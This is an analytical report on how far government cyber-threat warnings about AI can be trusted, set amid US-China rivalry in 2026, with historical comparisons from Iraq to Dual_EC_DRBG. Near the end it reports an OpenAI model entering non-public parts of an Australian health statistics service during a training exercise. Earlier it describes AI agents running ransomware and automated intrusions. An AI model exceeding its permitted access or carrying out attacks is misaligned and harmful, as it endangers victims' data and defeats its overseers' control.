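In 2024 the NCSC thought that a lack of training data would hold attackers back, because using AI in a sophisticated attack would require many good examples, such as working malware, as well as money and expertise in AI and hacking. But companies soon sold general models that were good enough at programming to help with an attack straight away. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to break into networks and steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Some of the organisations received ransom demands of more than $500,000.

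The NCSC could answer that theft and extortion are not "sophisticated", a word it did not define. It also hedged by assuming "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and by calling it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less over time.

The agency's other failure was its forecast in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to appear by 2027. Companies and news sites announced the first such attack three times in 2026:

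- In July the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, an attack in which an AI agent got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and encrypted 1,342 configuration items. When a login failed, the agent worked out why in 31 seconds. It did not save the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). Sysdig later said that a person had been involved in key stages, as UC Today reported in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*.
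- In August a headline in TechRadar, *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, gave the same distinction to the attack on Taiwanese government systems, although Taiwan's government had not said who was responsible.
- In November Google gave the title to the hackers behind exploit_agent, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google called attackers' adoption of such tools a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

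Google's case is the best evidence against the forecast, although attacking French websites through flaws with published patches is arguably not "advanced". OpenAI's newest models have also broken into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network with no planted weakness. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the NCSC called that result "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December. Since criminals have run a fully automated attack and models have carried out an advanced one in a test, the forecast holds only if it is read narrowly.

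The NCSC called such attacks "unlikely", which still meant a chance of about 30 per cent. The Brier score takes this into account by measuring how far each probability was from the outcome, so a lower score is better. Eight of the nine forecasts that can be scored came with a probability. Taking the midpoint of each range, the NCSC averages about 0.17 on these eight, which is better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50 per cent. The two failed forecasts account for nine tenths of its total score.

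Eight related forecasts are too few to show how good the agency is, and another reader might divide the assessments into forecasts differently. Some of the forecasts that proved right were also easy, such as the NCSC's judgement that criminals would almost certainly get better AI tools. Still, an agency that habitually exaggerated should have predicted things that did not happen, and neither of the NCSC's two failures was of that kind. Any exaggeration would be in its forecasts of overall volume and damage, which nobody can score.

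### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

American officials have warned since the 1990s of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise attack through computers that would cripple the country. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin said cyber attacks could be devastating and compared them with weapons of mass destruction. Brito and Watkins called such talk "alarmist rhetoric" in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). Their main complaint, in *Threat inflation in cybersecurity policy* (2011), was that the public could not verify the evidence for a serious threat. They were arguing against new federal rules and published their paper at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation.

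The critics were right that no such catastrophe was imminent, but serious attacks did follow. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread around the world and, by the White House's estimate, caused $10 billion in damage. In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* described the attack's impact on citizens as significant, and a hospital trust later confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

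Whether these attacks prove the officials right depends on what they meant by "Pearl Harbor". Hackers did switch off a power grid within five years of the warnings, but no cyber attack has killed thousands of people in one day. The officials gave no date, so people who still expect a catastrophe can say it has yet to happen. In Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, an early reply to Brito and Watkins, a computer security writer thought the subject deserved debate but disagreed with their conclusions.

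### Iraq's weapons

Brito and Watkins (2012) compared the warnings about cyber attacks with those about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and would probably have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009 if nobody stopped it.

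Government warnings about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion were specific and gave dates, but they were wrong. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

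State Department analysts had disagreed. They wrote in the estimate that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding a full nuclear weapons programme, and they doubted that the aluminium tubes it was buying were for enriching uranium. But the CIA dropped many of the qualifications from the version it published that month and did not name the agencies that disagreed, so the public saw more agreement than there was.

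Independent inspectors also looked for a revived nuclear programme in Iraq before the war. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of one.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change them. Its remit did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence. If the commission was right, most of the analysts believed what they reported, even though it was wrong.

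### Ukraine in 2022

The memory of Iraq made the next famous warning harder to believe. In early December 2021 American officials said Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps as soon as early 2022. They released satellite images of the build-up, and commercial satellite companies photographed the same camps, so journalists could check the build-up without trusting the CIA.

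Over the following weeks, American and British officials published far more intelligence than usual. On 17 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, attack with missiles and bombs, and then send tanks and soldiers towards targets including Kyiv. He acknowledged that people remembered earlier intelligence failures, and said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia changed course and proved him wrong. The next day President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack within days. Russia invaded on 24 February.

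Many governments had seen the same troops but drawn a different conclusion. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said French intelligence had expected the toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president had complained in January that the warnings were causing panic.

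American officials were not right about everything. They expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it did not. In early February they also said that Russia was preparing an elaborate fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, but no video on that scale appeared. Either the intelligence was wrong or Russia dropped the plan once it was public.

### Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei and ZTE "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence" and were therefore a threat to American security. The committee put some of its evidence in a classified annex and acknowledged that it had not tried to examine every technical weakness in the companies' products.

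The public evidence since then is disputed. News organisations have reported American claims that Huawei could secretly get into phone networks through equipment meant for police wiretaps. They have also reported an alleged malicious update from Huawei at an Australian phone company. Huawei denied both allegations. British officials had unusually good access to Huawei's products, because the company paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared engineers examined them. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software, but the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

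The committee was right on a narrower point. It complained that ZTE would not hand over documents about its business in Iran. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology there and to obstructing justice.

"Cannot be trusted" is a judgement about what a company might do on Beijing's orders, so a lack of proven sabotage doesn't refute it. Depending on a company can be dangerous for years even if nobody exploits that dependence. But nothing could prove such a warning wrong, and other governments had to decide how much to spend on replacing the equipment without knowing how likely the danger was.

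### The random-number generator

Cryptographers have a particular reason to distrust unexplained advice from the NSA. Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 America's standards agency, NIST, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one can multiply a point by a number easily but cannot feasibly work backwards. It also keeps a secret number, *s*. In each round:

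1. It calculates the point *sQ* and releases most of the digits of its first coordinate as random output.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses the first coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

An outsider who sees the output cannot work out *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover *sQ* from the output by trying the 65,536 possible values of the missing digits, and then multiply it by *d*:

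*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next secret number and, from it, all later output. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that the standard would allow such a back door. They did not accuse the NSA of building one. The agency had not explained how it chose the points.

In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using the generator and withdrew it the following year. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*. But the design was dangerous even for people who trusted the agency. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that someone had replaced *Q* with a different point, apparently taking over a back door that already existed.

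Unexplained advice from the NSA has also turned out to be good. In the 1970s the agency was involved in changes to parts of an encryption standard called DES, and many cryptographers suspected a back door. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that the altered parts resisted it unusually well. The agency had also pushed for a shorter key, which did make DES weaker. Cryptographers could not judge the secret advice until they had rediscovered the reasons for it. This history explains some of the suspicion that met the December statement on encryption. But NIST held a public competition to choose the post-quantum methods that the NSA now recommends, and researchers from many countries spent years attacking one another's designs.

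### What separated good warnings from bad

| Warning | Specific claim? | Date? | Evidence outsiders could check? | Disagreement made public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Yes | Yes, for a nuclear weapon | Little, and inspectors' findings pointed the other way | Only in part |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor" | No | No | Very little | By outside critics |
| Huawei and ZTE, 2012 | In part | No | Some, with the rest in a classified annex | None within the committee |
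| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes | Satellite images of the troops | By allied governments |

Specific claims and dates are useful mainly because they let people find out who was wrong. They did not make the Iraq estimate accurate, but without them the agencies could have kept saying that the weapons might turn up. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence on Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003, including drawings of the mobile factories. Outsiders could not check the drawings, whereas anyone with a commercial satellite image could count Russian tanks.

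Disclosing dissent among analysts would probably have helped most in 2002. Readers who knew that the State Department's analysts rejected the nuclear judgement would have had a reason to wait for the inspectors. But dissent does not show which side is right, and in 2022 the doubters were wrong. The NCSC gives probabilities in its AI assessments but doesn't say whether any of its analysts disagreed, so readers cannot tell whether a judgement was unanimous or a compromise.

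### Why nobody can compute a success rate

Warnings that prevent attacks can look like false alarms. If the hospital takes its old remote-access server offline after a warning and nobody breaks in, the warning may have prevented an attack, or no gang may have been interested. Suppose an agency issues 100 warnings, 80 of them about attacks that really are coming. If the people it warns stop half of those attacks, only 40 take place, and the agency seems to have been right 40 times when it was right 80 times.

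The "millennium bug" is the standard example. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that the programs would fail on 1 January 2000. Americans spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated, partly because some countries that spent much less also had few problems.

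Fame also distorts the record, because people remember disasters and embarrassments better than routine successes. If 900 of 1,000 warnings were right, but people remembered one in ten of the wrong ones and one in a hundred of the right ones, they would remember ten failures and nine successes. The older cases here are famous too, so the share that proved right is a poor guide to government warnings in general.

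A count of warnings also leaves out the attacks that agencies failed to warn about. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that Russian hackers had been inside American government departments for months, after getting in through software from a company called SolarWinds.

A fairer test would compare organisations that received a warning with similar ones that did not. The NCSC could try this with its Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in during the year to August 2026, according to Constantin. Comparing organisations that acted quickly with those that did not would mislead, because the quick ones probably have better security staff. But if the agency has too few staff to follow up every alert by phone, it could choose at random which organisations to call, then count how many in each group suffered serious damage.

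## Can a warning be true and serve rivalry at the same time?

A warning can be true and still serve a rivalry. For example, an agency could find a rival's hackers in a power company and wait until just before a vote to announce it. In 2026, danger and rivalry combined in at least four ways. Officials publicised true threats selectively, cited a real danger to support measures they already wanted, and may sincerely have believed what suited their institutions. The rivalry also gave both countries a reason to build hacking tools, which increased the danger.

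### True threats, but only the rival's

In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned about AI that can find and exploit flaws, and named two models, both American. Government testers had reported in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. Criminals could download Kimi K3 but could not get the American model Mythos, so a Chinese hospital had at least as much reason to worry about the Chinese model.

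A selection of true cases can give a false picture of the whole. Suppose an agency investigates 100 break-ins, and a rival state carried out 30 of them. If the agency publishes all 30 and only 10 of the other 70, the rival will account for 75% of the published cases but only 30% of the total. Outsiders cannot see the unpublished cases, so they can only compare the agency's list with those of companies and other governments.

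Western agencies are also selective about what they disclose, since they seldom publicise their own hacking. The NCSC at least accuses several adversaries. RUSI reported that Horne named Russia, China and Iran together in his June lecture.

### A real danger and an older policy

On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

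The danger Bessent described is real. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a DeepSeek model. But Washington first imposed the chip controls in October 2022, citing AI's military uses, before anyone had an AI agent that could run an attack. Washington would probably want the controls even if no criminal ever used a Chinese model.

The controls also address only part of the danger. They may delay the next Chinese model, but anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American lead helps defenders only if they can use the better models to repair their systems before attackers catch up.

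### Sincere and convenient beliefs

The NCSC's judgement that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure may be a sincere belief that also suits the institution. Nothing public suggests that its analysts doubted it. But they work for GCHQ, which watches Chinese hackers and also supplies staff to Britain's own hacking force. That force describes its covert operations as responsible. A GCHQ analyst could see Chinese access to a British network as preparation for an attack, but British access to a Chinese network as a precaution.

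Company leaders can have convenient beliefs too. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down for safety. In the same essay, he described Chinese leadership in AI as a serious threat to America and everyone else (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A slowdown could cost Anthropic money, which suggests he is sincere about the danger. But his belief about China gives his company a reason to keep building.

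Nobody is lying in such cases, so even leaking the agency's internal emails would not expose the bias. A second opinion from people with different interests is more likely to reveal it, as the State Department's dissent on Iraq could have in 2002.

### How rivalry creates the danger

The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if none of them wants a war. With AI hacking tools, it could work like this:

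1. The United States builds AI tools that find flaws and break into networks. Its officials call them defensive, because the tools reveal weaknesses at home and give early warning of a rival's plans.
2. Chinese officials cannot see what the tools are for. They know only that such tools could shut down a Chinese power grid, and they prepare for the worst.
3. China builds similar tools and breaks into American networks to learn what Washington is planning. Chinese officials call this defence as well.
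4. American agencies discover the Chinese programme, conclude that they were right to worry and build more.
5. Each government warns its public about the other. The warnings become more accurate with every round, because both sides really do have better tools.

The story would be the same if China moved first, and each government thinks the other did. Parts of it were visible in 2026, when Chinese commentators took the NSA's reported use of Mythos as a threat that China should be free to deter. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why hacking is especially easy to misread in this way. A state may enter a rival's network only to see what attacks are coming, but an attacker would begin the same way.

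Jervis illustrated the dilemma with a game called the stag hunt. In the version below, each government chooses whether to build offensive tools, and the numbers show how much it values each outcome.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

Each government does best if both hold back. But a government that holds back alone gets the worst result, so its choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to the rival building. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and building is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is below one third.

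Suppose a government puts *q* at 20 per cent and holds back. A warning from its spies then raises *q* to 40 per cent, so the government builds. If the rival notices and builds too, both end up with 2 instead of 4. The warning has come true, even if the rival had no plans to build when the spies issued it.

The model's assumption that neither side wants to attack may be wrong. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If Beijing wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a war, its hackers are not simply misreading American intentions, and American restraint might not stop them.

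### Telling defence from attack

Jervis thought the security dilemma would be milder if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Some uses of AI are recognisably defensive. An agent that installs updates on British servers cannot shut down a Chinese power station. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker protects both countries, and outsiders can see the patch. But years of hidden access to an American water company are hard to explain as defence, because the company holds little worth spying on.

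A model that looks for software flaws works in much the same way whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Britain's new vulnerability centre and a spy looking for a way into a ministry in Beijing could run the same model on the same software. They would differ in what they did with the flaws they found, and governments keep much of that secret.

China's draft export controls reflect the same difficulty. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, but would allow licensed exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, because customers can use it for attack or defence.

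Jervis also thought the dilemma would be milder if defence was easier than attack, because each state could then protect itself without threatening the other. The NCSC's view that defenders can keep a structural advantage is therefore encouraging for relations with China as well as for the security of hospitals. If Microsoft is right that attackers have gained the advantage, governments will feel more pressure to build offensive tools.

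### The six tests applied to five warnings

| Test | Five Eyes statement, June | American distillation advisory, September | NCSC forecasts, November | American cryptography statement, December | Chen Yixin's article, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | None: the agencies cite no incident or figure | Some: they name models and dates but withhold the records | Some: incident counts are public, but the intelligence on China is secret | None: the discoveries are unpublished | Some: he cites no incident, but outsiders have tested Mythos and the ordinary GPT-5.5 |
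| Cost to the issuer | Low: patches close some flaws that spies use, but the agencies gave this advice before | None visible: American companies would benefit | Unclear: Britain is spending £130 million, but partly on the NCSC's own projects | High: the government must replace its own encryption | Low: the advice steers users to Chinese products |
| Statements against interest | Some: the most alarming models in June were American | Few: the charge suits Washington | Strong: the NCSC expects defenders to keep an advantage | Strong: officials deny an "immediate and widespread threat" | Some: he concedes that American models are formidable |
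| Independent or rival agreement | Good on what AI can do, absent on "months" | Weak: China denies the charge, and the main witnesses are the injured companies | Good on attackers' use of AI, absent on China's intent | Good on replacing encryption, absent on the discoveries | Good on what AI can do, though partly from shared sources |
| Forecasts that can fail | No: nothing defines what will happen within months | No forecast, but the companies' records could refute the charges | Yes: they have dates and probabilities, despite some loose terms | No: officials give no date for any wider threat | No: he gives no date or probability |
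| Timing and naming | Little sign of strategy: it names no country and follows major model releases | Strong sign: it names only Chinese companies and defends American leadership | Mixed: it comes out annually and also names Russia and Iran | Little sign: it names no country and follows the companies' disclosures | Mixed: a yearly security event explains the date, but he names only American models |
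| **Verdict** | Probably sincere, but the timetable is untestable | Possibly accurate and clearly useful to the rivalry | Probably sincere, but the claim about intent is unproven | Probably sincere, but its accuracy is unknown | Largely accurate about AI, and selective about its source |

The tests measure different things, so counting how many each warning passes would be misleading. Officials gave up something of value to issue the December statement but provided little evidence, so a reader has good reason to think they believe it but little means of knowing whether they are right. The September advisory has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It contains more detail than the other American warning, and the detail may be correct, but the NSA, CISA and FBI gave up little to publish it.

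### The cost of each mistake

Readers can err by dismissing a sincere and accurate warning or by accepting a strategic one without good evidence. Which error is worse depends on what they would do in response to the warning.

Suppose a serious break-in would cost the hospital with the remote-access server £5 million, and spending £50,000 a year on faster updates would halve the chance of one. The spending pays for itself if the yearly chance of a break-in is above 2 per cent. If the hospital already puts the chance at 5 per cent, and would raise it to 8 per cent if it believed the NCSC, it should spend the money whether or not the agency is exaggerating.

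Suppose a government is considering a ban on Chinese AI models in infrastructure. Replacing them would cost £500 million. It would prevent £1 billion of damage if Beijing planned to use them in an attack, and none otherwise, so the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of such a plan is above 50 per cent. In the earlier Bayesian example, a warning raised a reader's belief to 39 per cent if the agency gained from alarm, but to 79 per cent if it had little to gain. With those figures, the ban would be worthwhile only if the agency had little to gain from alarm.

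People can dismiss a true warning without deciding that it is false, and doing so leaves systems exposed. When Lee visited Taiwan in July, officials and business leaders kept citing, without much alarm, the 2.4 million daily intrusion attempts that the island's security bureau had counted on government networks in 2024. The figure reached 2.63 million in 2025. The official response was slow. Most of those attempts were probably automated probes that failed, but with so many every day, nobody can tell from the count when the attacks become more capable. The eight AI agents that took personnel records from Taiwanese government systems did so also in July.

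Accepting a strategic warning can do damage too. The American order of June cut off defenders in allied countries along with potential attackers. Suspicion can also harm innocent people. The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias. As in the stag hunt, each restriction or public accusation may also persuade the other government that its rival is preparing for conflict, which makes holding back less attractive.

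If a hospital buys better backups and the decision proves mistaken, it can reverse it the next year. Governments find it harder to reverse an export control or a ban, because companies and officials adapt to it and the other side retaliates. Measures against a country should therefore require stronger evidence than measures that protect a network.

### Steps that make sense either way

The Five Eyes agencies' advice on patching, exposure and rehearsal protects the hospital whoever attacks it.

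The hospital should also control its own AI agents. In August the NCSC urged organisations to limit what agents can access, monitor them and make sure people can shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). An agent can do something its owner never approved, and an American agent with an administrator's password could do as much damage as a Chinese one.

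Replacing old encryption also makes sense without any claim about China. NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* predates the American statement of December. The roadmap gives organisations until 2028 to find what they need to replace, until 2031 to make the most urgent changes and until 2035 to finish. The reason to act is progress in quantum computing, whoever achieves it. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, cites an estimate that breaking today's encryption would take fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The 2019 estimate was 20 times higher.

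Other measures depend more on what the Chinese government does or intends:

- Banning Chinese models from infrastructure makes most sense if Beijing can influence their behaviour or cut off future versions. A company can get some of the benefit without a ban by listing every model it uses, testing each one and keeping a replacement ready, which also protects it against a faulty American model.
- Restricting chips makes sense if slowing Chinese AI reduces the danger by more than the resulting hostility increases it. Evidence that criminals use AI does not settle that.
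- Sanctioning a Chinese company requires evidence against that company. A forecast about what China will do by 2028 is not enough.
- Blocking distillation is sensible for an American company whoever is copying its model. The argument for involving the NSA is stronger if Chinese companies pass what they learn to the state.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments kept talking about AI while trading accusations. The idea of formal talks dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May, but most of the progress came in September. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two sides agreed in May to start talks, while Lim and Kok say that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

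| Date in 2026 | Talks | Accusations and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing | |
| 8 September | | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying models |
| 13 September | | Chen warns about two American models |
| 20 September | Officials meet in New York, and Washington proposes an alert system for AI incidents | |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | |
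| 16 October | | China proposes export controls on AI technology |
| 16 November | | Washington tightens its chip controls |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree on human involvement in military decisions | |
| 20 November | | Two House committees publish their report on Chinese models |

China's commerce ministry said the September meeting included the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The agenda was narrow. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, which matter a great deal to Beijing.

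The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late at night, a few hours after the Washington summit ended, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. Before the announcement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The Americans called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text says "AI".

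Neither government publicly promised to limit its hacking. They also left the channel's purpose vague. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two countries to define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens if one fails to report.

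A channel through which the United States and China could explain AI incidents to each other could be useful in a security dilemma. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, Beijing might have taken it for an NSA attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same explanation, so it would need to include evidence such as the model's activity records.

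The channel also works only if somebody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that an alert system requires the two sides only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a system was achievable but would do little to reduce competition, and pointed out that it did not involve the companies.

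The talks can serve the rivalry too. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China's negotiators can presumably learn about American AI in the same way.

### What they refused, and whether the accusations mattered

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, Beijing's spokesperson Mao Ning had criticised "closed and exclusive" small circles when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported.

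Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. As he described it, the agreement would cover a missile strike more clearly than an AI agent secretly breaking into a power company. Most of the hacking in the warnings falls well short of a "major military operation", so the agreement probably doesn't cover it.

The accusations did not stop the talks. Reuters reported on 4 September that officials were preparing a meeting for the middle of the month. The American agencies published their advisory on distillation four days later, and China called it "groundless", but the meeting went ahead. Beijing reacted more strongly in May 2014, when it suspended a joint working group on cyber issues after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking.

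The accusations may still have affected what the two sides discussed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that sensitive subjects such as distillation and the use of AI as a weapon could wait for later meetings, once there was more trust. The two governments accuse each other over those subjects, so the talks began with accidents, which they can discuss without either side admitting deliberate wrongdoing.

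Pressure can also help negotiations. In September 2015, after Washington threatened sanctions over hacking, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. There is no public sign that the 2026 accusations produced a similar concession.

Both governments had promised another AI exchange in November, but by 17 November they had not announced a separate date for it. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
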